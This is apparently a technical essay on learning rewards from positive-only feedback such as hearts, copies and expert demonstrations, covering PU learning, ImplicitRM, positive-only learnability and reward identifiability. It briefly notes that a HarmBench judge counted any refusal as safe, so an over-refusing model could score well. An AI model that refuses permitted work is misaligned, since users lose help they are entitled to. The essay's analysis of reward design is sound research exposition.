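Economists have studied the same problem since at least 1980, when Dale Poirier modeled pairs of decisions where a researcher sees only the joint result. *Who presents and where?* (2020) applies his model to research seminars. A talk takes place only if a department invites the speaker and the speaker accepts, and the records show only the talks. The model lets the speaker's age affect acceptance but not invitation, which helps separate the two decisions. It also assumes a particular mathematical form for both.

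Weng and Engelhard tested how much the choice of features matters. They simulated 4,000 patients with four features: two determined who had the condition, and two determined how soon it was diagnosed. Half the patients had the condition, and half of those had no diagnosis by the end of the study. Weng and Engelhard write that the method of Bekker and colleagues "completely fails" when it can use all four features to model both the condition and its diagnosis. When they specified which two features affected diagnosis, the method ranked patients almost as well as a model trained on the true labels.

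Weng and Engelhard also show that diagnosis times can help, if the study lasts long enough for every case to be diagnosed. Timing is less useful for hearts, because a satisfied user who never gives hearts will look the same as a dissatisfied one, however long the company waits.

This assumption is credible when the people giving feedback cannot see some of the features, or when those features don't affect their willingness to respond. It might hold for a laboratory measurement made after the fact. It is doubtful for hearts, because humour and warmth probably affect both whether people like a reply and whether they react to it. Willingness to respond can also depend on the user. Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski (2026), in *PU classification under Non-SCAR*, give the example of customers whose chance of leaving a positive rating depends on their age, their engagement and how often they buy.

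The company might instead look for something that affects only propensity, such as the size of the heart button. If a larger button doubles the number of hearts on answers, and users like the answers just as much as before, then propensity has doubled, but the company can't tell from this whether it went from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%.

### Assuming a formula for both factors

Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that approval and propensity are both logistic functions, meaning that each is a weighted sum of the features converted into a probability. They prove that the endorsement rates then determine both sets of weights, but not which set belongs to approval. To decide which, they assume that the approval weights have the larger sum of absolute values.

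That rule could easily choose wrongly for hearts, because the total includes the constant term, which is large in magnitude when a probability is close to zero. For a typical message, a propensity of 5% gives a constant of about −2.9, while an approval rate of 60% gives about 0.4. Unless approval varies much more with the other features, the rule will identify propensity as approval. A company that followed it would reward its assistant for whatever makes satisfied users press the button.

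The proof also needs features that take many values. If the only feature is whether a response is a farewell, an answer or a refusal, logistic functions can reproduce any approval rates strictly between 0 and 1, so assuming a logistic form excludes almost nothing. With richer features, the answer depends on the logistic form being correct, because other curves that fit the same endorsement rates would divide them differently between approval and willingness to endorse.

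### Propensity that rises with approval

People may be more willing to endorse what they are more likely to approve of. The PU literature calls this the *probabilistic gap* assumption, after the difference between the probabilities of approval and disapproval. Bekker and Davis show that this assumption preserves the ranking, because if p(x) is higher for one behaviour than for another, e(x) is higher too, and so is their product. Farewells would then be better than answers, and the second account of the log would be impossible.

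The assumption does not determine how often users approve of anything. They could approve of 100% of farewells, 99% of answers and 98% of refusals, with propensities to endorse what they approve of at 4%, about 2.02% and 0%. *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022) gives a family of solutions in which the approval rate p(x) is the Nth root of q(x) and the propensity e(x) is the remaining factor of q(x). Users approve of 20% of farewells and 14% of answers if N = 2, and 72% and 68% if N = 10.

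Bekker and Davis give the example of advertisements, which people click more often when they are more interested, but note that clicks also depend on where an advertisement appears on the page. For hearts, the assumption is most plausible among replies of the same kind, shown in the same way to similar users. It is hard to defend when comparing a farewell with a factual answer. It can also fail when tastes differ, because p(x) measures how many people approve, not how strongly. For example, a joke that 30% of users love may get more hearts per satisfied user than a correct answer that 90% find adequate.

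### Two conditions that determine both factors

Under SCAR, an anchor set or irreducibility can determine the class prior. Gerych and colleagues prove that neither is enough once propensity can vary freely, because even an anchor set leaves approval undetermined for all cases outside it. They propose two stronger conditions.

One is separability, under which p(x) is always 0 or 1. Every behaviour with a positive endorsement rate then has an approval rate of 100%, and its propensity equals its endorsement rate. In the example, approval is 100% for farewells and answers and, if approved behaviour always has a positive propensity, 0% for refusals. Gerych and colleagues have in mind questions such as whether a photograph contains a dog. The condition could also suit demonstrations of a task with a clear test of success, but it doesn't suit hearts, because tastes differ.

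Their other condition is that propensity is proportional to approval, e(x) = k·p(x), and that users are certain to approve of at least one kind of behaviour. Then q(x) = k·p(x)², and k is the highest endorsement rate in the data. If everyone approves of farewells, approval is 71% for answers and 0% for refusals. This condition is more demanding than a rising propensity because it fixes the exact rate of increase and requires everyone to approve of the most endorsed behaviour.

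In their experiments, Gerych and colleagues created propensities that satisfied one condition or the other. The method designed for the condition that held usually gave the best estimates. On census records with overlapping classes and proportional propensities, the method that assumes certainty misclassified 75% of cases, compared with 25% for the method designed for proportional propensities. Someone who has only endorsements cannot tell which method to use.

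### ImplicitRM

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for language models. Its example of feedback is copying. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but they rarely copy a comforting reply in a personal conversation, even if it helped them. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, is meant to learn what users like despite such differences.

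ImplicitRM divides replies into four groups by whether the user likes the reply and whether they are inclined to act. Users copy only the replies in the group where both are true. The table shows how 1,000 farewells would divide under the two accounts above, with hearts in place of copies.

| Group | Likes it | Disposed to act | Share of all farewells | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
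| Positive and active | yes | yes | pe | 40 | 40 |
| Negative and active | no | yes | (1 − p)e | 10 | 40 |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | p(1 − e) | 760 | 460 |
| Negative and passive | no | no | (1 − p)(1 − e) | 190 | 460 |

The 40 farewells with hearts belong to the first group. The other 960 are silent, and the log doesn't show which of the remaining groups they belong to. ImplicitRM estimates this with two small neural networks, one for preference, p, and one for propensity, e. Both take their input from the same language model, whose own weights stay fixed. Training repeats three steps:

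1. Use the current values of p and e to calculate the probability that each silent reply belongs to each group.
2. Train the preference network to predict membership of the two positive groups.
3. Train the propensity network to predict membership of the two active groups.

Under the first account, the preference network learns from 40 farewells with hearts and 760 silent ones that it counts as liked. That makes 800 out of 1,000, so its estimate stays at 80%. Under the second account it learns from 40 and 460, and its estimate stays at 50%. In general, if p·e already equals q, the new estimate of p is

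q + (1 − q) · p(1 − e)/(1 − pe) = pe + p(1 − e) = p.

The same calculation applies to e. So every pair of estimates with the right product is a stationary point of training, at least for networks flexible enough to represent that pair.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from users' true preferences. The theorem assumes that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The two positive groups together contain exactly the replies that users like, so adding their true probabilities gives p(x). But the data do not identify these probabilities, as the two accounts of the farewells show, and the theorem does not provide a way to find them.

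Bekker and colleagues had examined a loss with the same formula, apart from a small constant that ImplicitRM adds. They found that it is biased when the weights come from the model's own predictions, even if the propensities are correct. The loss is zero for a model that predicts approval of everything. ImplicitRM holds the weights fixed during each update, so it doesn't minimize this loss directly. Still, its updates don't change a model that predicts a preference of 100% for every reply and a propensity equal to the endorsement rate.

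### What could break the tie

The losses for preference and propensity are symmetric. Exchanging p and e swaps the "negative and active" group with the "positive and passive" group, leaves the other two unchanged, and turns the preference loss into the propensity loss. The two networks also have the same layers and receive the same features, so the method has no restriction like the one Bekker and colleagues use to separate approval from propensity.

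The small constant, ε, doesn't distinguish the factors either. ImplicitRM adds it to the numerator for each of the three silent groups. The formula implies that, with fully flexible networks and enough training, this gradually pulls p and e towards the same value, close to the square root of q, or about 20% for farewells and 14% for answers. Networks that start with equal predictions and receive equal updates would reach nearly the same estimates without the constant. These estimates rank replies by endorsement rate, just as a model that only predicts hearts would.

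Factors other than the losses could favour one solution, such as the random starting weights, the limited flexibility of the networks and the point at which training stops. None of these carries information about what users like, though labels used for tuning could. An earlier version of the paper, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference* (2026), describes tuning on a separate validation set but doesn't specify whether that set's labels were true preferences or simulated copies.

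### The ImplicitRM experiments

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which people or language models had rated replies. They counted ratings on one side of the median as positive and the rest as negative. To simulate copying, they hid the labels of randomly chosen positive replies until a set proportion remained visible, and treated all other replies as having received no feedback. The test data kept their true labels.

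Random hiding gives every liked reply the same propensity, so SCAR holds. The simulation assigns different probabilities of acting to liked and disliked replies, but acting on a disliked reply produces no copy, so the data don't record it. The experiments therefore never test the situation that motivated the method, in which people copy factual answers more readily than conversational ones.

The table shows R², a measure of how closely the predictions match the true labels, where 1 is perfect.

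| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM with propensity frozen | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although a competing method, SelectMix, had a smaller average absolute error on the first two. ImplicitRM's advantage over treating silence as dislike was largest when users rarely copied the replies they liked. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher when users copied a tenth of those replies, and about 0.10 higher when they copied nine-tenths.

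A method can raise R² without separating preference from propensity. Suppose users copy a tenth of the replies they like. A model that predicts copies will give a reply that everyone likes a score of 0.1, although the reply's true label is 1. A method that gave preference and propensity equal values would score the reply at 0.32, the square root of 0.1. Taking square roots moves this score closer to 1 and leaves the ranking of replies unchanged, so even this method could improve R² substantially in this test.

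The version with frozen propensity did worse, and Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that propensities differ between replies. But their simulation rules this out for the replies that users like. More likely, the frozen network had the wrong propensity and training could not correct it.

They also used the learned rewards to train two language models to handle harmful requests safely. For the larger one, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, the safety score on the HarmBench test was 0.84 with the reward learned by treating silence as dislike, 0.91 with the best competing reward and 0.93 with ImplicitRM. The gains were consistent across three tests and both models. The judge, another language model, was told to count any refusal as safe, so a model that refuses too much could score as well as one that refuses only harmful requests. The rewards were again learned from data in which every liked reply was equally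 likely to be copied.

A more relevant test would give factual answers a higher propensity than conversational replies, keep approval equal for both, and check whether the learned rewards were also equal. If the preference network can use every feature that the propensity network can, ImplicitRM's objective does not favour equal rewards over higher rewards for factual answers.

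## What can be learned from positive examples alone

A company with a chat log can see which replies got no hearts, but a robotics laboratory may have only a file of expert demonstrations. From these good attempts alone, it needs a rule for judging every attempt the robot might make. To make this problem easier, theorists usually assume that every case is either good or bad, that the examples are a fair sample of the good cases, and that the correct rule belongs to a class the learner knows in advance. These assumptions initially leave out differences in taste and in willingness to endorse.

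If the class includes a rule that accepts everything, positive examples still cannot eliminate it, because it agrees with all of them.

### Learning in the limit

E. Mark Gold studied this problem in 1967 as a model of how children learn a language. In his model, a language is a set of strings. The learner receives strings from the language one at a time, in any order, and every string in the language appears at least once. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right language for good, though it may never know that they have.

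Gold proved that some simple classes are impossible to learn this way. Let L₁ contain only the number 1, let L₂ contain 1 and 2, let L₃ contain 1, 2 and 3, and so on, and let L∞ contain every positive whole number. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a proof that works for any such nested sequence. Show the learner 1s until it guesses L₁, then 1s and 2s until it guesses L₂, and continue in the same way. There are two possible outcomes:

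- The learner keeps moving on to the next language. It then changes its guess forever, although the full sequence of examples contains every number, so it never identifies L∞.
- The learner never settles on some Lₙ. We can then go on showing it the numbers from 1 to n forever, and it never identifies Lₙ.

Negative examples would remove the problem. The learner could list the languages as L∞, L₁, L₂, … and always guess the first one that agrees with the data. If the right answer is L₃, learning that 4 is not in the language eliminates L∞. Positive examples alone would never eliminate L∞, so the learner would keep guessing it.

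The languages here are lists of numbers, and the class is unlearnable because of how they are nested. Johnson points out that cognitive scientists have often misread the theorem as a claim about complicated grammars. The theorem also covers learners with built-in preferences. For example, a learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits the examples will identify every Lₙ, but not L∞.

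Dana Angluin later found the condition that separates the learnable classes from the others. Each language needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its strings that no smaller language in the class contains, and the learner must have a procedure for finding these sets. After seeing the tell-tale, the learner can guess the language without the risk that a smaller one is correct. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite subset of it fits inside some Lₙ.

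Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, describe a class of languages that Angluin proved learnable, each defined by a pattern such as "a, then any string, then b". If the string in the middle cannot be empty, every example is at least as long as its pattern, so one example leaves only finitely many candidates. If the string may be empty, this argument fails, and Daniel Reidenbach proved that the class is then unlearnable for several alphabet sizes.

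### The cautious learner

Gold sets no limit on how many examples the learner may need, but the usual modern standard, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984, does. The learner must reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples that depends only on ε, δ and the class. That number must be enough for every rule in the class and every distribution of cases. Accepting a bad case and rejecting a good one both count as errors.

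The *version space* is the set of all rules in the class that accept every observed good example. The *closure* is the set of cases that all the rules in the version space accept. Cases in the closure are certainly good. If a case is outside the closure, at least one rule that fits the data rejects it, so the examples cannot show that it is good.

A cautious learner accepts only cases in the closure, much as some training methods keep a policy close to its data. It never accepts a bad case, but it may reject good ones.

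Suppose a robot must grip a glass firmly enough to hold it but not so hard that it breaks, so the acceptable forces form an interval. If the demonstrations used 4.1, 5.0 and 6.3 newtons, every interval that fits them includes all the forces from 4.1 to 6.3. For any force outside that range, some interval fits the demonstrations and leaves it out. The closure is therefore the span of the sample. If the forces follow a continuous distribution, the span of n demonstrations misses on average 2/(n + 1) of the good grips, which is half of them for n = 3 and 2% for n = 99. With 93 demonstrations, we can be 95% sure that the span misses no more than 5%, whatever forces the experts tend to use.

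Now suppose an attempt is good if a weighted sum of the robot's speed and load stays below a limit, and nobody knows the weights or the limit. On a graph of speed against load, the good attempts fill a half-plane, the area on one side of a straight line. The closure of a sample is its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the points. A straight line can separate any point outside the hull from the sample.

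This time caution can be very costly. Imagine 1,000 possible settings of speed and load that lie on a circle, and 20 demonstrations. A straight line can cut any single point off a circle, so the following situations are both possible:

- All 1,000 settings are good and equally common.
- One setting is bad and accounts for half of all attempts. The other 999 are good and equally common.

The demonstrations look almost the same whether all the settings are good or one is bad, because the bad setting never appears among them. The cautious learner accepts at most 20 of the settings, since the hull of points on a circle contains no other point of the circle. If all the settings are good, it rejects at least 98% of good attempts. A learner that accepts everything is wrong about half of all attempts if one setting is bad. Accepting some of the unseen settings reduces one error but increases the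 other. More demonstrations would help with 1,000 settings, but a circle can contain any number of settings, so no fixed number of demonstrations is always enough.

### Which classes are learnable

The general result uses the *VC dimension* of a class, the largest number of cases that its rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A class is learnable from both good and bad examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Mihály Geréb-Graus proved in 1989 that a class is learnable from good examples alone exactly when the class of all finite intersections of its rules has finite VC dimension. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that the cautious learner succeeds whenever any learner can.

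| Class | VC dimension | Closure of a sample | VC dimension of intersections | Learnable from good examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | Span | 2 | Yes |
| Upright rectangles | 4 | Smallest upright rectangle around it | 4 | Yes |
| Half-planes | 3 | Convex hull | Infinite | No |

The intersection of two overlapping intervals is another interval. But intersections of half-planes include polygons with any number of sides, and these can pick out any subset of points on a circle. The laboratory could therefore learn separate limits on speed and load, which form a rectangle, but not a single limit on a weighted sum of the two.

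### Learners that must choose a rule from the class

The convex hull is not a half-plane, so a learner that returns it is not *proper*. A proper learner must return a rule from the original class, which matters to anyone who wants the learned rule to have the same form as the true one. In ordinary learning, this requirement doesn't change which classes are learnable, but Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues proved that it does when there are only positive examples.

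Suppose a lock opens with a master code, 0, and one other code, which is either 1 or 2. The learner sees only codes that opened the lock, and so far everyone has used the master code. The cautious learner accepts only 0. A proper learner must also accept either 1 or 2. If it picks the wrong one and half of all attempts use that code, it misjudges half of all attempts. Choosing between 1 and 2 at random would still leave a 50% chance of picking the wrong code.

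Randomness is much more useful if the second code could be any number. A proper learner that doesn't randomize always names the same second code after seeing a given number of master codes, say 57. It fails if the true code is 58 but nobody uses it, and half of all attempts are 57. A learner that picks at random from 1,000 codes has at most a 0.1% chance of picking any particular wrong one, so on average it wrongly accepts at most 0.1% of attempts. The chance that it wrongly accepts more than 5% is therefore at most 2%. This guarantee holds only if people choose their codes without regard to the learner's pick, because someone who searched for codes that the learned rule accepts would find the wrong one.

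The general condition is *uniform exterior separability*. For every tolerance η, there must be a number M, the same for all samples, such that for any sample that fits some rule in the class, we can list M rules from the version space, and at most a share η of them accept any given case outside the closure. A learner can then pick a rule from the list at random. With unlimited second codes, a list of 1/η pairs with different second codes is enough. If the second code can only be 1 or 2, at least half the pairs in any list must share the same second code.

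Ben-David and colleagues proved that a class is properly learnable exactly when it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension. Some condition like this is necessary. For any case x outside the closure, some rule in the class accepts all the examples and rejects x. If that rule is correct and x makes up half of all cases, accepting x is a serious error. The learner gets the same examples whichever such x is the common one, so its chance of accepting each one must be small.

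This result refuted Balas Natarajan's 1987 conjecture that a class is properly learnable only if every closure is itself a rule in the class. The counterexample is the class with the rules {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every i ≥ 3. A sample of 1s and 2s has the closure {1, 2}, which is not in the class, but the learner can output {1, 2, i} for a randomly chosen i.

It can even do so without a random number generator. If the sample contains plenty of both numbers, the learner uses the number of 1s as i, because that count varies unpredictably from sample to sample. If the sample contains a single 1 and many 2s, the learner returns {2}, which rejects the 1 even though it is a known good example. Ben-David and colleagues proved that any deterministic proper learner that can learn this class must sometimes reject at least one of its examples.

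### When the answer depends on the axioms of mathematics

A learner cannot get randomness from the data if all its examples are identical, as when everyone uses the master code. Deterministic proper learning therefore requires a third condition, that the closure of each individual good case is a rule in the class. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) showed that whether the three conditions are enough depends on how many possible cases there are.

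The paper's main example has a very large set A and separate markers b₁, b₂, b₃, and so on. Each rule accepts either a single case or all of A plus one marker. If the examples include two different members of A, the closure is A, which is not a rule, so the learner must either discard most of its evidence or accept a marker that might be bad. To be safe, a deterministic learner has to choose different markers for different samples.

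If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can treat its members as points on a line. It finds a rational number that splits the sample into two sizeable groups, counts the examples below that number, and uses the number and the count to choose a marker. For much larger sets, a theorem by Paul Erdős and Richard Rado rules out every such scheme. No matter how the learner assigns markers to samples of a given size, A has an infinite subset on which the learner treats all samples of distinct cases alike. If the examples come from that subset, the learner either discards most of them or always picks the same marker, which may be a common bad case. The AI model GPT-6-Pro suggested using this theorem.

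The standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, do not settle one case between these sizes. Mathematicians write the sizes of infinite sets as ℵ₀ (the size of the set of whole numbers), ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The first size larger than all of these is ℵ_ω. The axioms do not determine whether there are more than ℵ_ω real numbers. If there are, a deterministic learner exists for the example in which A has size ℵ_ω. If the generalized continuum hypothesis holds, which is also consistent with the axioms, no such learner exists.

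This does not affect data that a computer can store. Texts, digital images and recordings of robot movements are finite strings of symbols, so there are only as many of them as whole numbers. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the three conditions are sufficient on every domain smaller than ℵ_ω, which includes domains of this size.

### What unlabeled cases add

An unlabeled sample shows which cases are common, and this is the information missing from the circle example. If one bad setting accounts for half of all attempts, it will make up about half of the laboratory's unlabeled log and none of its demonstrations. The laboratory can then choose the half-plane that accepts every demonstration and as few unlabeled attempts as possible.

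Even if all the settings are good, this method can reject some of them, but the rejected settings all lie in a single gap between neighbouring demonstrations. On average, the widest gap covers about 18% of the circle with 20 demonstrations and 3% with 200. These figures hardly depend on the number of settings.

*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) analyses this method, which Bing Liu and colleagues introduced in 2002. The method learns every class of finite VC dimension d if some rule in the class makes no errors. Apart from logarithmic factors, d/ε good examples and d/ε unlabeled cases are enough to reach error ε, and no method can succeed with substantially fewer good examples.

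Mansouri and Ben-David also identify the classes that require unlabeled data. The *claw number* of a class is the largest h such that, for every n ≥ h, there is a set of n cases from which the rules can reject any h and accept the rest. It is 1 for half-planes, because a line can separate any one point in a set on a circle from the others, but not any two. It is 0 for intervals, which cannot reject only a middle point. If the claw number h is at least 1, a learner needs at least about h/ε unlabeled cases, however many good examples it has. The classes with a claw number of at least 1 are exactly those whose intersections have infinite VC dimension.

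Unequal propensity is also less harmful here than when tastes differ, where it can reverse the ranking of two replies. Suppose every kind of good case appears among the examples at least r times as often as it would in a fair sample, so that e(x)/c is never below r. Mansouri and Ben-David show that the learner then needs about 1/r times as many good examples, but no additional unlabeled ones. Unequal propensity only delays learning in this case, because a single example proves that a case is good.

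The examples must still come from the population in which the learner will use its rule. If a laboratory's demonstrations may include good settings that never occur in practice, the amount of data needed can depend on the number of possible cases. Mansouri and Ben-David prove a bound which implies that, for one class of VC dimension 1 on a million cases, a learner needs at least about 680 samples of both kinds combined to guarantee 5% error with 95% confidence.

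All of these guarantees also assume that a perfect rule exists, which is unlikely for hearts. Suppose that all replies look the same to the learner and that users like either 90% or 10% of them. The learner then sees the same liked and unlabeled replies in either case. Accepting every reply is wrong 90% of the time if users like 10%, and rejecting every reply is wrong 90% of the time if users like 90%. In each case, the opposite choice would be wrong only 10% of the time. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that when α is unknown, no learner can guarantee an error below max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α) times that of the best rule, which is nine times in this example. They also give a method that comes arbitrarily close to this limit.

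### Unlabeled data from a different population

A laboratory might have an unlabeled log from another factory but not from its own. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, show that such a log can be enough if it covers everything that is common in the laboratory's own population. Formally, if D\* is the real distribution and D is the distribution of the log, every set of cases S must satisfy

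D\*(S) ≤ D(S)^(1/q) / σ

for known constants σ, between 0 and 1, and q, which is at least 1. If half the log comes from the real population and the rest is irrelevant, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1.

Choosing the rule that accepts the fewest unlabeled cases can now fail. In the following example, two rules accept all the demonstrations, and rule A is correct.

| Kind of attempt | Share of log | Share of real attempts | Rule A | Rule B |
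|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and in use | 40% | 50% | accepts | accepts |
| Good but never used here | 30% | 0% | accepts | rejects |
| Bad, similar to good ones | 10% | 20% | rejects | accepts |
| Clearly bad | 20% | 30% | rejects | rejects |

Rule A accepts 70% of the log and rule B only 50%, so the method chooses rule B, which is wrong about 20% of real attempts. Lee and colleagues solve this by repeating the search about 1/ε times, each time on the part of the log where the earlier rules might still be wrong. Here the laboratory would discard the attempts that rule B rejects and search again. Rule A accepts fewer of the remaining attempts than rule B does. The final rule accepts only attempts that both rules accept, and it makes no errors on real attempts.

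This procedure can learn every class of finite VC dimension d, including half-planes. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs (d + log(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q) good examples and as many unlabeled cases. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as much data if q = 1 and sixteen times as much if q = 2. The procedure usually outputs an intersection of several rules from the class, and Lee and colleagues show that a learner restricted to single rules cannot give the same guarantee.

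## Which behaviours an endorsement-only reward leaves undetermined

A rule that only separates a robot's good attempts from its bad ones does not rank the good ones. Reinforcement learning uses a reward to rank them, so it matters which rewards fit the data and whether optimizing them leads to different behaviours.

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f. It takes a reward R and returns the data that R would produce if the supply were unlimited. Two rewards belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Unlimited data lead a learner to the right group, but give it no reason to prefer one member to another. The task is a function too. For example, g(R) might be the set of optimal policies under R. The ambiguity is harmless for that task if

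f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The same data can therefore be good enough for one task and too ambiguous for another.

### Potential shaping

Very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a robot bringing a tray to a guest can go straight there, spilling a little, for a reward of 5, or stop at a table to steady the tray and arrive one step later, for a reward of 10. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, so stopping is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and is the better choice.

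If we now give the table a "potential" of 4, the robot gains 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 when it reaches the table and loses 4 when it leaves.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to guest | 5 | 5 |
| Start to table | 0 | 3.6 |
| Table to guest | 10 | 6 |
| Table back to start | 0 | −4 |
| Total value of stopping at the table | 9 | 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9 |

The robot cannot gain anything by walking back and forth either, since 3.6 − 0.9 × 4 = 0. In general, *potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is the only change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal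 policies without further knowledge of the environment.

### What demonstrations and comparisons determine

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of learning a reward from demonstrations. Ng and Russell formalized the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and assumed that the expert behaves optimally. This assumption does little to narrow down the reward. Every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so a zero reward fits any demonstration, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward that fits the demonstrations, is small, and makes the expert's action much better than the next-best one. Like irreducibility, these added preferences are conventions that the data cannot confirm.

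A stronger assumption about the expert excludes the zero reward. Skalse and colleagues consider an expert who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If this expert never carries the tray straight to the guest, going straight must be worse than stopping. The expert's choices in every state then determine which actions are optimal, but not how much worse the others are, so going straight could be worth 8.9 or −1,000.

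Many methods assume instead that experts make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliable the expert is. With β = 1, the expert would stop at the table 98.2% of the time, because stopping is worth 4 more than going straight. Anyone who knows β can work backwards from 98.2% to the difference of 4. The only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and changes that leave each action's average immediate reward the same. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes similarly that in maximum-entropy models, which also build in randomness, a constant reward no longer explains every possible behaviour.

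Comparisons can reveal slightly more. Skalse and colleagues prove that if annotators compare complete attempts and make mistakes in the same way, their choices determine the reward except for rewards on steps the robot can never reach and potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. If annotators never made mistakes, their choices would reveal less, since we would learn only the order of the attempts. For example, ranking a full tray above a half-full one, and a half-full one above a dropped one, does not determine whether the robot should choose a certain half-full tray or an even chance of a full tray or a dropped one.

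Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most of these sources, though not error-free comparisons, is harmless for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, but can matter a great deal in a new one. Suppose pushing a glass along a counter breaks it half the time, and the average reward for pushing is 0. The reward could be 10 for an intact glass and −10 for a broken one, 0 for both, or −10 for an intact glass and 10 for a broken one. In a kitchen where pushing always breaks the glass, the reward for pushing would be −10, 0 or 10 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can give any average value to any action whose consequences change. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the same problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement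 learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) shows that demonstrations from a second environment can reduce it.

### How endorsements differ

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes feedback as a choice from a set of options. A demonstrator chooses one attempt out of all those they could have made, and an annotator chooses one of two. Either way, we learn that the person prefers one behaviour to another. A user with a heart button chooses only whether to tap it, so they haven't rejected any other reply. A heart shows that someone found a reply good, but not whether another reply would have been better. The paper also cites evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. If hearts work the same way, an assistant with a reputation for good answers will get fewer hearts for them.

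A stop button also gives one-sided feedback, but in the opposite direction. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, someone who doesn't press it prefers to let the robot continue, so silence is informative. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity than unlimited stops, demonstrations or corrections. But with a small number of randomly chosen queries in a grid world containing lava, a simulated agent learned more from stops than from comparisons. The simulated teacher's stops were concentrated just before the agent entered the lava, a warning that hearts don't provide. The two random attempts in a comparison rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

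Hearts also differ in f, the rule that turns a reward into data. Skalse and colleagues assume that f is known for demonstrations and comparisons, but for hearts it includes the unknown propensity, so each group contains pairs of a reward and a propensity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a similar problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann analysed in 2018. A learner that favours simple explanations, and infers both a person's reward and their way of acting on it from the same behaviour, always has degenerate solutions available. For hearts, one such solution is that everyone approves of everything, which gives every reply the same reward, much as in Ng and Russell's zero solution.

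Assume for now that the company wants the reward for a reply x to be p(x), the probability that users approve of it. The values of p(x) that are consistent with the hearts then depend on whether the reply is untried, unendorsed or endorsed.

### Untried behaviour

The data contain no information about p(x) for a reply the assistant has never given, but a trained reward model will still produce a score for it. Suppose the endorsement rate is 1% for replies of 100 words, 2% for 200 words and 3% for 300 words, and the log contains nothing longer. A straight line predicts 10% for a reply of 1,000 words. A curve that levels off at 300 words predicts 3%, and one that peaks there may predict zero. All three fit the log exactly, so the score for the longer reply depends on the kind of model the company chose.

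When an expert demonstrates a task, the absence of a behaviour can be informative, because the expert could have chosen it. But when a reply is missing from an assistant's log, it is because earlier versions of the assistant didn't write it, so users never had a chance to reject it.

Even demonstrations give limited information about severe dangers. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) considers industrial robots that work beside people and could injure them. Engineers cannot list every catastrophic outcome in advance, so the paper proposes learning from experts who avoid them. Suppose an expert could have taken one particular dangerous action in each of 10,000 demonstrations and never did. In the model above with β = 1, we could be 95% confident that the action is at least 8 units worse than the safe one, but we could not tell whether it is 9 units worse or 9 million.

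### Unendorsed behaviour

Suppose an assistant has given three kinds of reply many times without getting a heart. One restates the user's question, another lectures the user about manners, and the third recommends a command that deletes the user's files. The first is dull, the second is disliked and the third is catastrophic, but the feedback on all three is identical. Under SCAR, an endorsement rate of exactly zero means that nobody approves of the reply, so all three get a reward of zero. A probability of approval can't go below zero, so a policy trained on this reward loses no more by recommending the destructive command than by restating the question.

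Without SCAR, an endorsement-only reward may also leave correct refusals undetermined. An assistant might refuse to tell someone how much of a medicine would be dangerous to another person, and also refuse to answer a harmless question about cleaning products. If neither refusal ever gets a heart, the assistant cannot learn from hearts when to refuse. Asking every user for a verdict might not help with the first case, because the person who wanted the information may sincerely disapprove of the refusal. The company would need to decide whose approval counts.

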